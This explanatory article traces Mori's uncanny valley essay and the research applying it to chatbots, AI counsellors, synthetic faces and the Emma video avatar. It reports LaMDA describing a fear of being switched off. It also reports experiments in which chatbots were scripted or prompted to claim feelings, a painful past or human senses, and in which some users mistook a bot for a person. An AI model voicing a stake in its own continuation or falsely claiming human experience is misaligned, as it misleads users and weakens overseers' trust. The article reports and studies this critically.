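# Masahiro Mori's uncanny valley and humanlike AI: chatbots, synthetic voices and companions

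## Mori's 1970 essay and the evidence for a valley

The uncanny valley is a proposed dip in the warmth people feel toward things that look or act almost human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori (1927–2025) described it in 1970, in a short essay for *Energy*, a magazine that the oil company Esso published in Japan. Mori was then a professor of control engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. He worked on robots for nearly 40 years and founded Robocon, a robot-building contest on Japanese television, according to the Institute of Science Tokyo's *Obituary* (2025).

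Mori said the essay drew no response. Interest outside Japan grew only after a robotics conference in 2005, and psychologists, animators and film critics have since adopted the idea. Commentators now also apply it to chatbots, synthetic voices, AI-generated faces and AI companions (chatbots or avatars that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support). Most of these have no body, so they differ somewhat from anything Mori wrote about.

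### The essay

The authorised English translation of Mori's essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), is a few pages long and contains no data. It opens with two examples of mathematical functions. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster, and people come to expect that more of one thing always brings more of another. But a hiker climbing to a summit sometimes has to walk downhill. Mori thought making robots look human was like the hike. He drew a curve with human likeness on the horizontal axis and *shinwakan* on the vertical axis. Translators now usually render *shinwakan* as "affinity", meaning the warmth or closeness a person feels toward a thing.

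An industrial robot sits near zero on both human likeness and affinity, because it has no face or legs and people feel almost nothing for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is partway up a hill, because children grow attached to such toys. The curve reaches its first peak at moderate likeness and high affinity, then plunges below zero. Mori put a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom, and from there the curve climbs to a healthy person at the second peak.

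In Mori's original example, a prosthetic hand has wrinkles, veins and even fingerprints, and at a glance it passes for real. When somebody shakes it, the limp, boneless grip and cold skin produce the uneasy, chilling sensation that later studies call eeriness. The hand's appearance alone does not cause this reaction, since the person has to touch it and discover the mistake. Mori also looks beyond appearance when he discusses bunraku, the Japanese puppet theatre. Up close, a bunraku puppet is less realistic than the hand, but it can win a great deal of affinity from a seated audience that is absorbed in the play and watching the puppet's eyes and hands move.

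Mori argued that movement makes the whole curve steeper. A switched-off industrial robot is just a greasy machine, but people begin to feel something for it once its gripper moves with the speed and acceleration of a human hand. Movement also makes things already in the valley eerier, such as a prosthetic hand that flexes its fingers. A workshop of mannequins that started moving at night would be like a horror story. Mori described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so that it could smile. Its designer said speed was crucial to the smile, which turned creepy at half speed.

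Mori only briefly discussed why people feel this way. He wrote that a healthy person who dies goes cold, pale and still, and so drops from the second peak to the bottom of the valley. He had no doubt that the eerie feeling is part of an instinct for self-preservation that guards against nearby dangers such as corpses and other species, rather than storms and floods, but he admitted that he had not thought deeply about it. In 2017, aged 90, he told CNN that he did not know why such feelings occur, according to Tokyo Tech's *Professor Emeritus Masahiro Mori, founder of Robocon, talks to CNN* (2017).

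Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, because aiming for the second risks a fall into the valley. He predicted that a deliberately nonhuman design could achieve a safe level of affinity. One of his examples was glasses, which do not look like eyeballs but which people find charming. He also admired a wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues. It had jointed fingers, no fingerprints and the natural colour of the wood, and it did not seem eerie.

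Mori held to this advice four decades later. In the interview that Kageki (2012) published as *An Uncanny Mind*, he said that he always told designers to stop at the first peak, and that a robot that looks exactly like a human did not interest him. He described the valley as advice to people who design robots more than as a scientific statement. He had read about brain-wave studies that supported it and appreciated the research, but he thought it left open the main question of why people feel eerie, since that feeling is what causes the brain waves to change.

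When Kageki raised the view that humans are machines engineers could build, Mori answered that he did not know about the mind, and that humans would never solve the problem. He could not say whether a computer would one day be in a bad mood or come to dislike somebody.

That remark is as close as the interview comes to chatbots. The essay is about robots and prostheses, which it compares with puppets, masks, dolls and corpses, and none of its examples holds a conversation. Other people have applied the curve to conversational AI. This may be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, consider Mori's idea general enough to cover domains beyond mechanical devices.

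### Eerie or uncanny, familiar or warm

The English phrase "uncanny valley" for Mori's *bukimi no tani* dates from a 1978 book by the curator and critic Jasia Reichardt. She did not speak Japanese and worked from a summary, as Karl MacDorman, a robotics researcher at Indiana University, explains in *Masahiro Mori und das unheimliche Tal* (2019). MacDorman first translated the essay in an hour one night in 2005, at a lab in Osaka, and produced the authorised version with Kageki in 2012. He thinks "eerie" would have been clearer for *bukimi*, and Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation* gives "Valley of Eeriness" as the more accurate title. He kept "uncanny" because English readers already knew it.

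The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson makes a broader complaint in *No Place for Robots* (2020), arguing that the word "uncanny" led many writers to tie Mori to Sigmund Freud and the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch, who both wrote about the uncanny but whom Mori's essay never mentions. MacDorman agrees that Mori drew on neither, and the two differ more over what the valley is than over the word. Robertson holds that the valley has no fixed place on a graph because the person who is startled creates it, and age, culture, education and much else probably shape whether that happens. Robertson also points out that the graph most English readers know is a redrawing. Mori's simpler graph showed only a toy robot and a bunraku puppet, with nothing in the valley between them. His fuller one placed a physically disabled person in the valley, which Robertson takes as a sign of callousness. MacDorman's version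 leaves that person out.

Robertson's most interesting objection is that Mori ignored time. In work by the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, observers needed about two seconds to realise that a slightly moving figure was an android. Robertson infers that any eerie feeling would last only a moment. This seems hasty, since the two seconds measure how long people took to recognise the android, not how long they felt uneasy. Still, it is fair to ask how long unease lasts with products that people use every day for months.

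*Shinwakan* is harder to translate because Mori coined it. Reichardt chose "familiarity", but enemies can be familiar to each other without any warmth, and it is unclear how anything could be less than zero per cent familiar. Mori suggested "affinity". MacDorman told Live Science that *shinwakan* is the sense of being in the presence of another human being, a meeting of minds, and that the uncanny is the moment when that sense breaks down.

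The wording of the questions experimenters ask participants affects the results. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, give the example of the conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*. Viewers might feel warmly toward him and still find the animation uncanny. A study that measures only liking could miss this.

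### What counts as human likeness

The horizontal axis also has problems, which a story told by the puppet-theatre playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724) helps illustrate. A court lady ordered a wooden statue of the man she loved, exact down to the pores and the number of teeth. When she saw it up close, she found it vacant and eerie. Her passion for the man cooled as well, and she got rid of the statue.

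In *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, MacDorman (2025) reads Chikamatsu as dividing realism into four zones. The unreal, at one end, lacks authenticity. Next, conceptual realism uses story and stylisation to convey what characters want and feel. Surface realism copies outward appearance, and the real lies at the far end. MacDorman matches these zones to Mori's industrial robots, humanoid robots, androids and real people, although Mori arrived at his idea independently. Unlike Mori's curve, the one MacDorman draws for Chikamatsu has a first peak higher than its second, because Chikamatsu thought good art more captivating than life.

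The distinction explains some odd placements in Mori's graph. He put the noh mask of an old man close to the human end and the mask of an emaciated man, which represents a ghost from hell, in the valley. Neither mask is carved more realistically than the other. In 2005 Mori suggested placing the face of a Buddhist statue above and to the right of the healthy person, as if it were more human than a human. He told Paré and Grimaud (2012), in *Le Bouddha dans le robot*, that the meaning of resemblance is a question more for philosophy than for robotics.

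Mori never treated likeness as purely visual, which gives some support for placing chatbots on his curve. But it also means that likeness is not a single quantity that an experimenter can increase step by step.

### Testing for a valley

In a full uncanny valley, affinity rises, falls and rises again as human likeness increases. Showing this pattern requires at least four levels of human likeness. Kätsyri and colleagues take these levels from Mori's own examples: an industrial robot (neutral), a toy robot (positive), a prosthetic hand (negative) and a healthy person (very positive). Three levels are enough to show the dip alone, provided that the middle one scores lower on affinity than the other two.

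An experiment that compares only two levels of human likeness can show a difference between them, but it can't distinguish a valley from a continuing decline. If people find a humanlike assistant eerier than a plain one, their affinity might recover as the assistant becomes more humanlike, or it might keep falling all the way to the human end.

Kätsyri and colleagues screened the literature against these requirements and kept 17 articles. Affinity rose with human likeness in seven of the nine studies that tested for it. The dip appeared in only one of the eight studies that tested for it. In that experiment, people found pictures of prosthetic hands eerier than pictures of mechanical or human hands.

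Two meta-analyses from 2022 drew on more evidence. In one, Diel and colleagues pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found an average Hedges' *g* of 1.01, a difference between conditions of about one standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The least precise results tended to be the largest, which often means that small studies with null results went unpublished. Without the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68. Diel and colleagues also excluded 26 otherwise eligible studies that reported too little to calculate an effect, a problem that arose mainly with null results. They still concluded that the effect is real, based on a separate check of the distribution of significance levels.

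The average combines an effect of 1.34 for the climb out of the valley toward real humans with one of 0.64 for the descent from the first peak. The descent is the distinctive part of Mori's claim, because people would prefer real humans to near-humans even if liking simply rose with human likeness. The evidence for the descent is weaker, which Diel and colleagues attribute to the measures. They argue that questions about liking and warmth favour anything humanlike and so understate the fall, while questions about eeriness detect it better.

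Mara and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, analysed 49 studies in which people met real robots, or saw them in pictures or video, and rated their human likeness and likeability on the same questionnaire. The studies covered 3,556 people and 131 ratings of robots. Liking rose with likeness, then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the likeness scale, without a fall. But almost no robot averaged above 3.5 out of 5 for likeness, and a third of the ratings were of a single model, the humanoid NAO. Because there are so few data beyond the point where the valley should begin, Mara and colleagues say that they can neither confirm nor reject the drop. Movement made robots seem more human but changed neither how much people liked them nor the shape of the curve. This is evidence against Mori's claim about movement, but it is not conclusive, because only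 19 of the results involved static robots.

The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Diel and colleagues included distorted faces and images that blend a robot's face into a person's, which experimenters can make as close to human as they like. Mara and colleagues left blended images out because they can contain visual glitches that no real robot has. The better evidence for the whole curve comes from two large studies that MacDorman cites in the Chikamatsu paper. In one, from 2020, 358 people rated 182 headshots of robots and humans; in the other, from 2022, 539 people rated 251 full-body shots. Both reproduced the curve's characteristic shape. A valley seems to exist for some pictures of near-human faces and bodies, under conditions that researchers have not fully identified. It is unclear how far this applies to a long conversation.

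Researchers have proposed many explanations for the valley. In the mismatch account, eeriness comes from features at different levels of realism, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for this account, but too few studies to judge another, in which the unease comes from uncertainty about whether the thing is a human or a machine. In the threat avoidance account, which develops Mori's own guess, eeriness is an evolved defence against dangers such as disease from corpses.

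More recent work that MacDorman describes also favours a perceptual explanation. People find humanlike robots about as eerie after a twentieth of a second as after three seconds. This explanation fits a face with the wrong eyes better than Mori's handshake, which becomes eerie only with the discovery that the hand is artificial. It fits chatbots even less well, because text has no face or skin to get wrong. Researchers who extend the valley to chatbots have turned instead to the theory that eeriness comes from perceiving a mind in a machine.

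## Chatbots that talk about their feelings

In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational AI, had become sentient. LaMDA had described a fear of being switched off, which it compared to dying. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) opens with this episode, which it says left people both fascinated and uneasy. LaMDA's replies were only text, so the unease counts as an uncanny valley effect only if the concept covers the kind of mind a machine seems to have as well as its appearance.

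Psychologists can study this reaction without settling whether LaMDA felt anything. Mind perception is their term for judging that something has a mind, whether or not it does. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, distinguish two dimensions of mind perception. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or hunger. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. People credit adult humans with both, but credit machines with some agency and very little experience.

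### The computer that could feel

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that a humanlike robot is unnerving because its face, and especially its eyes, leads people to see feelings in it. On their account, people think machines are by nature unable to feel, so a machine that seems to feel violates a deep expectation. Unlike theories about odd faces, this theory predicts that a machine with no humanlike features would still be unnerving if people thought it could feel.

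Their first experiment used Kaspar, a lifelike robot built at the University of Hertfordshire. They showed each of 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of two 12-second videos. One showed Kaspar's face, and the other showed the robot from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 1.77 with the face visible and 1.32 without it. People who saw the face also thought the robot was more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control. The ratings for pain and fear partly accounted for the difference in unease.

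The effect is small. Even with its face showing, Kaspar scored below 2 on a scale up to 5. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching. The link with experience is only a correlation, so the second experiment matters more.

In that experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, another that it could plan ahead and control itself, and the third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The feeling computer scored 3.27 for unease, compared with 1.22 for the ordinary computer and 1.36 for the planning computer, which did not differ significantly from each other. Nobody saw the computer, so its appearance did not vary between groups. A decade before LaMDA, Gray and Wegner inferred that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving too.

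They then reasoned that a human who can't feel should also be disturbing, because people expect humans to feel. Another 44 people saw a picture of a man with a short description. He scored 2.88 for unease when the description said that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear, against 1.88 when it called him quite normal and 1.98 when it said that he could not plan or make goals. This result counts against the view that machines are eerie simply because they come too close to being human, since the man's body was entirely human and he lacked a feature that people expect humans to have.

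Gray and Wegner asked another 28 people how well various mental terms describe typical humans and typical computers. The gap between humans and computers was about as wide for agency as for experience, so if people simply dislike machines with human qualities, the planning computer should have unnerved them too. Gray and Wegner concluded that people's gut expectations about minds differ from the opinions they state, which is plausible but also convenient for their theory. They also accepted that mind perception cannot fully explain the uncanny valley, partly because monkeys seem to show one too.

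### Appearance against mind

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) held appearance constant by showing 92 people the same pre-recorded scene in a virtual reality chat program. In the scene, two digital characters had an emotional, empathic conversation. Participants differed in whether they thought humans or computers controlled the characters, and whether they thought the characters were following a script or acting for themselves. People who took the characters for autonomous AI found them eerier, but rated them as no less humanlike or attractive.

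The phrase "uncanny valley of mind" in their title is now the usual name for the idea. Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, define it as aversion to machines that behave, think or even feel too much like humans. They suggest that such machines threaten people's sense of what makes humans distinctive. This explanation differs from Gray and Wegner's because a machine that plans or creates could pose the same threat without seeming to feel anything.

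The evidence on planning is mixed. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The uncanny of mind in a machine*, ran four online experiments with written descriptions of robots. Robots that could feel were the eeriest, but robots that could plan were also eerier than robots described as mere tools. The effect was weaker for robots working in nursing, where people may expect or want some feeling. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, ran two larger preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Among 391 German speakers, a robot that could both think and feel scored 3.38 for eeriness on a 7-point scale, against 1.91 for a tool. Among 617 Americans, the scores were 3.78 and 2.40. These results are solid, but they can't separate the effect of thinking from that of feeling, because the robot had both abilities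 or neither.

Grundke and colleagues also found that the gap between the two robots was wider among people who already disliked robots and narrower among those who enjoy dealing with technology. Almost everyone showed the effect to some degree.

Calling these results a valley is a stretch. Each experiment compares two or three kinds of machine, too few for the four-level test of Mori's full curve. Grundke and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that researchers use "valley of mind" only for the initial decline. Nobody has shown that people warm again to a machine whose mind seems fully human.

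MacDorman raised a different problem in a 2024 meta-regression, which pooled many studies and tested which of their features predicted the size of the effect. As Jang and colleagues summarise it, a machine's physical appearance often affected eeriness more than any experience ascribed to it. Telling participants that a machine could feel had a negligible effect when they could see it as well as read about it. On this evidence, Gray and Wegner's computer may have been so unnerving partly because people had only a description to judge it by.

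This challenge is serious for robots but less damaging for chatbots, since the user of a text chatbot also has little else to go on. MacDorman himself thinks that mind perception remains important for AI without a body and will probably matter more as AI advances. The bigger problem with applying these experiments to chatbots is that the experimenters told people that the machine could feel. Participants believed it, or at least played along, and rated the Delta-Cray's capacity for experience at 4.53 out of 5. Somebody talking to a chatbot has only the chatbot's own claim as evidence, and can decide that it is false.

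### An AI counsellor with a painful past

Jang and colleagues tested what happens when the machine itself makes the claim. They recruited Korean university students in November 2025 and analysed responses from 193. Each student had one short text session with Cure, an AI counsellor, about academic stress, relationships and time management. The session was fully scripted, and students used buttons to choose from prewritten replies.

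Cure's picture was either a stock photograph of a woman or an AI-generated image of a faceless robotic device, and its script had one of three levels of self-disclosure. With no disclosure, Cure stated as a general fact that high expectations make it hard for many people to move forward. With low disclosure, it attributed the problem to students it had counselled, who had told it that they felt overwhelmed and frustrated. With high disclosure, it said, "I have also felt held back by high expectations." In a separate check, 41 adults read all three versions and credited Cure with more experience at each higher level of disclosure.

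The main outcomes were intimacy, meaning how close students felt to Cure, and trust, meaning their confidence in its ability as a counsellor. The averages below are on 7-point scales, adjusted for what the students already thought about the minds of AI counsellors.

| Outcome and picture | No disclosure | Low disclosure | High disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy, machine-like picture | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
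| Intimacy, human photograph | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Trust, machine-like picture | 4.12 | 4.37 | 3.60 |
| Trust, human photograph | 3.19 | 3.83 | 4.26 |

Intimacy rose at each step of disclosure with the human photograph, but with the machine-like picture it peaked at low disclosure and then fell back to about its starting level. Ratings of how authentic Cure seemed followed the same pattern. Trust did too, but more weakly, and with the machine-like picture it did not differ significantly between any two depths of disclosure. Social presence, the sense of being with somebody, was instead highest at low disclosure for both pictures, although with the photograph the fall from low to high disclosure was not significant.

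The clearest result is that the same words had different effects depending on the picture beside them. For intimacy, this holds up well after correction for the number of tests. Jang and colleagues go further and call the rise and fall under the machine-like picture "uncanny valley-like". They argue that the high-disclosure script was a strong sign that Cure could feel, which clashed with the expectation that machines do not. They doubt that Cure was merely oversharing, because students did not rate that script as more inappropriate than the others.

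The comparison with Mori calls for caution. With three depths of disclosure, the study could detect a rise and a fall in intimacy, but not a recovery. Intimacy also returned only to its level with no disclosure, whereas Mori's curve falls below zero. The students did not rate eeriness or discomfort. They felt less close to the machine-like counsellor when it claimed to have suffered, but people can feel distant from something without finding it creepy. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend measuring eeriness in future studies.

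In the low-disclosure version, Cure retold other people's hurt, while in the high-disclosure version it claimed the hurt as its own. Jang and colleagues did this to keep the content of the advice the same, and they admit that it changed whose experience was disclosed as well as how deep the disclosure went. The high-disclosure version is also less believable, because an AI counsellor could well have heard from many struggling students but has not sat an exam or worried about its parents' expectations. Students may have rated that version lower because they thought it was false, and the experiment did not measure whether they felt deceived.

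The trust scores give this explanation a little support. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024), people played games for money with bots that differed in how much agency and experience (the capacity to feel) they seemed to have. Perceived agency affected how far people trusted a bot, while perceived experience affected how generous they were. If that carries over to counselling, a stronger impression of feeling should have little effect on trust in Cure's competence, though an implausible claim could easily damage that trust.

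The students' ratings of how humanlike Cure seemed raise another problem. These ratings used pairs such as fake and natural, or machine-like and humanlike. With the machine-like picture, they rose from 3.13 to 4.24 and then fell to 3.26 as disclosure deepened. Intimacy fell along with these ratings, whereas in Mori's valley affinity falls because a thing has become more humanlike. Of the six groups, the one that found Cure most humanlike also felt closest to it, and the one that found it least humanlike felt least close. A steady rise in closeness with humanlikeness would fit that pattern just as well as a valley.

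This argument depends on what goes on the horizontal axis. There was a peak followed by a drop if the axis shows the strength of the humanlike cues a designer adds, but there is no sign of a valley if it shows how humanlike the chatbot seems. The evidence on perceived humanlikeness is shaky, because the test of whether the picture changed how disclosure affected it narrowly missed significance. Oddly, the photograph of a real woman made Cure seem less humanlike overall than the faceless device did, perhaps because a real face beside scripted replies looked fake.

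Finally, the peak in intimacy is uncertain because it occurs in the group with the machine-like picture and low disclosure, the only group from which Jang and colleagues excluded people. They removed 21 of its 52 members (40 per cent) because an unusual number of responses had arrived there in a short period, from people who differed from the rest of the sample before the session began. Something had probably gone wrong, since the other groups had between 30 and 34 members. The study was also not preregistered, and Jang and colleagues had predicted that disclosure and appearance would interact, but not the shape of the interaction. They disclosed all this and analysed the unscreened sample in an appendix, but the result needs a preregistered replication before anybody builds a product around it.

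### Chatbots without a face

Jang and colleagues did not test a chatbot without a picture, although many people use chatbots that way. Earlier experiments with text chatbots fill some of the gap, but most were not about feelings.

Two studies date from 2019, before modern language models. *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?* (Skjuve, Haugstveit and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Ciechanowski and colleagues, who compared people's physiological and reported responses to a text chatbot and to one with an animated avatar. The signs of an uncanny valley were weaker for the text chatbot, which fits MacDorman's view that appearance causes much of the uncanny effect.

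Skjuve and colleagues ran the other with 28 people in Norway, who each made small talk with "Ann" for about 15 minutes. Ann was either a researcher or Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several prizes for humanlike conversation, and half the participants were misled about which one they were talking to. The researchers suspected this would push Ann into the valley, but it did not. People found the conversation more pleasant with the human, whether they believed Ann was a human or a chatbot. The chatbot scored 5.71 out of 10 when people took it for a human and 4.00 when they knew what it was, but the difference was not significant in such a small sample.

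The participants' explanations are more useful than the scores. Those who had chatted with Mitsuku complained about cryptic, irrelevant and wrong answers, and one called the conversation "messy and annoying". A few found Ann rude or sarcastic. A low rating for a chatbot may therefore reflect irritation with a product that doesn't work properly, and researchers can distinguish this from eeriness only by asking about eeriness directly.

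Chatbots now make far fewer such mistakes, so researchers have to produce the strangeness on purpose. For an MIT master's thesis also titled *The Uncanny Valley*, Kishnani (2025) had 60 people chat by text for five minutes. Twenty talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to "Converse like you are human but not quite. Be in the uncanny valley." Another 20 talked to GPT-4o when it was instructed to behave like a human who can eat, smell and breathe, and the last 20 talked to Kishnani.

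On a 5-point scale, the supposedly uncanny bot scored 3.37 for likeability, against 4.07 for the humanlike bot and 4.13 for the human. Kishnani concluded that the uncanny valley appears in text. But the uncanny bot also scored by far the lowest for humanlikeness, at 2.20 against 3.26 and 3.38, and none of its 20 users took it for a person. Something in the valley should seem more human than the less humanlike things that people are comfortable with, whereas in these results likeability rose with humanlikeness. The study had no ordinary, openly artificial chatbot for comparison and didn't ask about eeriness. The nearest measure, how safe people felt, was almost identical for all three.

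The prompt seems to have produced a bot with an odd personality. Its conversations kept returning to existence, mystery and the cosmos, which could put people off for reasons unrelated to its being nearly human. More surprisingly, in the other two groups, six of the 20 people who talked to the humanlike bot thought it was human, and 12 of the 20 who talked to Kishnani thought they were chatting with an AI. At least in a short chat, people can no longer reliably tell from text alone whether they are talking to a human or an AI.

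Jang and colleagues also review studies closer to the LaMDA case. In a 2023 study, Chung and Kang found that a chatbot that answered users' painful stories with deep disclosures of its own failed to create intimacy, and that its humanlike emotion unsettled some users. In a 2020 study, a chatbot that disclosed things about itself encouraged people to share more over time. Talk of feelings can therefore disturb people in text alone, but does not always. Nobody has yet traced how eeriness changes as a text chatbot makes stronger claims about its feelings.

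The evidence supports some emotional restraint in chatbots that present themselves as machines. With a machine-like picture, Cure did best when it drew on what other people had told it. A chatbot can do this without pretending to have suffered, provided that those people are real. The results for the human photograph favour more emotional talk, but Jang and colleagues warn against treating them as a recommendation. With that photograph, the deepest disclosure raised Cure's authenticity score from 2.88 to 3.86, although the experience it described had never happened, so avoiding the valley in this way makes a false claim easier to believe.

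## The Emma avatar, AI-generated faces and synthetic voices

On 9 November 2026 Nuance Labs, a start-up in Seattle, released Emma, an AI avatar that holds live video conversations. Emma has a moving, photorealistic face and speaks its replies, so it is much closer to Mori's robots and puppets than a text chatbot is. Nuance Labs reports in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) that early users often found Emma both amazing and slightly unsettling.

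### How Emma works

Three former Apple researchers founded Nuance Labs in early 2025, according to Schlosser's *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression* (2026). One of them, chief executive Fangchang Ma, thought existing avatars lacked polish and also had a structural problem, according to The News International's *Ex-Apple researchers want to make AI voicebots feel human* (2026).

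Voice chatbots usually run three programs in sequence. The first turns the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads it aloud. Roy, Raiman and colleagues, in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, blame such chains for awkward pauses and unnatural turn-taking. A "full-duplex" model instead listens and speaks at the same time. Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, compares the chain to a walkie-talkie and full duplex to a telephone. Nuplex 1.0, the model behind Emma, also generates the face, so Emma can start to look confused or raise an eyebrow while the user is still talking. If the user's camera is on, Emma can also talk about what it shows.

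Emma's face and voice come from Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old actress and dancer in California, who worked with Nuance Labs to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks. The company argues that AI-generated faces usually go wrong because the model either averages many people's expressions, which makes them muted, or is trained to produce a recognisable "joy" or "anger", which makes them cartoonish. Emma instead has one person's habits, such as a long blink for emphasis, a squint, and eyes that wander off and come back.

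The company tested Emma's timing on 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations. It compared when each system began its reply with when the person in the recording had answered. Nuplex's timing overlapped with the human timing 89 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the next closest system. Speed alone does not explain this result, because some rival systems answer faster than Nuplex and others more slowly.

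The gap probably overstates Nuplex's advantage a little, because the company reached two of the rivals, GPT-Live and Gemini Live, over the internet, so their times include network delay. The test also measures only when a reply starts. A system could score well with a strange face or a foolish answer, and nobody rated eeriness. Nuance Labs itself says that benchmarks for this kind of system do not yet reflect what users experience.

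### What unsettled people

Goffney has tried talking to Emma once. "It was so uncanny," she told Newsweek in Skinner's interview, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. She compared it to looking in a mirror, with "the mirror not doing the same thing I'm doing". Few other users will meet a moving copy of themselves.

The reaction that spread furthest was to an 80-second clip of Emma malfunctioning. Someone testing whether Emma was an AI asked it to repeat the letter A 100 times, and after a few repetitions it made noises resembling screams and laughter, according to LADbible's *AI chatbot that looks just like a real woman has meltdown* (2026). In *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (2026), Courquet-Lesaulnier describes eyes that twisted and a voice that switched between a growl and a squeal. She showed the clip to her son, who took less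 than 20 seconds to ask her to turn it off.

The cause is unconfirmed. LADbible reports that the company had already published a list of things Emma can't do yet, including singing and reliably counting the letters in a word. The company had also warned that Emma sometimes interrupts people and misreads conversational signals.

Mori's remarks about movement partly explain this. The smiling robot at the Osaka exposition turned creepy when its smile ran at half speed, and a late reply or a fixed stare is a similar mistake. In *This Seattle Startup Is Building The First Emotional AI*, an Upstarts Media journalist describes an early demonstration video from the company in which the speaker's tone was stiff and his gaze hardly changed. The journalist thought at once of the uncanny valley. The letter A clip is a more extreme case, because a face and voice that had been behaving like a person's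 suddenly stopped doing so, much as Mori's prosthetic hand passes for real until somebody shakes it.

Courquet-Lesaulnier says that people were also freaked out when Emma asked, "What do I get out of this?", because for a second it sounded as though she expected an answer. Gray and Wegner's theory fits that reaction better than Mori's does, since the question has little to do with movement and suggests that the machine wants something. A single viral clip can't show how much of the unease came from the question and how much from the noises.

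Timing also doesn't explain well why Emma unsettles people when it works properly. By the company's own measure, Emma times its replies almost as a person would, yet its first users were still uneasy. The Upstarts Media journalist reacted similarly to a second demonstration video, which lacked the stiffness of the first and was "unsettlingly natural". There may be small errors that nobody has measured, or people may dislike how good the imitation is, or that a machine appears to be paying attention to them. Mori's prosthetic hand unsettles people by surprising them, whereas people who open Emma's website already know they will meet an AI.

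Some of the hostility toward Emma is about AI in general. Courquet-Lesaulnier finds Emma's eyes soulless and compares watching the avatar to watching a vampire size up its prey, but she also connects Emma with fears of human extinction and job losses. Someone with those worries might find any lifelike avatar sinister.

### Race and disclosure

Goffney is Black, so Emma appears to be a Black woman. Within days of the launch, critics called the avatar "digital blackface", a term for the use of Black people's images, voices or mannerisms by non-Black people online. Hill (2026) reported the backlash in *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*. Courquet-Lesaulnier sees in Emma the old "mammy" stereotype of a Black woman who soothes everybody and to whom people can say anything. She quotes the critic Rebecca Carroll, who called wanting to simulate an exchange with a Black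 woman "weird and gross".

Jalloh treats consent and payment as settled, because Goffney licensed her own likeness and the company paid her. She objects that the company has not said who took part in deciding that the product's face should be Black. She adds that a licence covers what an actress agrees to today, but not what a later owner might have the face say or sell.

Goffney answered part of the criticism in a question-and-answer video on TikTok. She said she had asked for limits on Emma's ability to discuss politics, race and religion because she wanted Emma to have an identity separate from her own. Emma is clearly Black, she said, but "she is not going to talk about that with you". The limits protect Goffney from having Emma's opinions on these subjects attributed to her, but they leave Jalloh's question unanswered, and some critics may think that a Black face that won't discuss race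 makes the problem worse. More realistic movement would not resolve the objection either, because it concerns what Emma represents.

Nuance Labs has a firm rule about disclosure. Emma never claims to be human, and the company refuses developers' instructions to make any of its avatars claim to be human or pose as a real person or company. The rule is easy to follow at present because users must be adults and must visit a website to find Emma. Jalloh expects similar avatars to appear in customer service, teaching and advertising, where people have not gone looking for an AI and may not realise they have met one.

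### Faces that cause no unease

By 2022, people could not reliably tell AI-generated still images of faces from photographs of real people. For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid (2022) used 400 photographs of real people and 400 faces made by Nvidia's image generator StyleGAN2. They asked 315 people to sort a selection into real and synthetic. Average accuracy was 48.2 per cent, slightly below chance. Another 219 people learned what errors to look for and got feedback after every answer, but their average accuracy was only 59 per cent.

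A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The difference is small, but an uncanny valley would have made the synthetic faces seem less trustworthy than the real ones. Nightingale and Farid suggested that the synthetic faces looked more like an average face, which people tend to trust.

In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Elizabeth Miller and colleagues showed 124 people white faces from the earlier study. The participants judged about 66 per cent of the AI faces to be human, compared with about 51 per cent of the real ones. The effect was specific to white faces, probably because StyleGAN2 had learned mostly from photographs of white people. The AI faces were well proportioned, familiar-looking and not very memorable, and people wrongly took these qualities as signs that a face was real. The participants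 who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident.

This is compatible with Nuance Labs' complaint that averaging makes faces look muted, because an average smile may look lifeless in a conversation even though an average arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth is attractive in a photograph. A still picture also doesn't show reactions, so it avoids most of the mistakes that reveal a video avatar as artificial.

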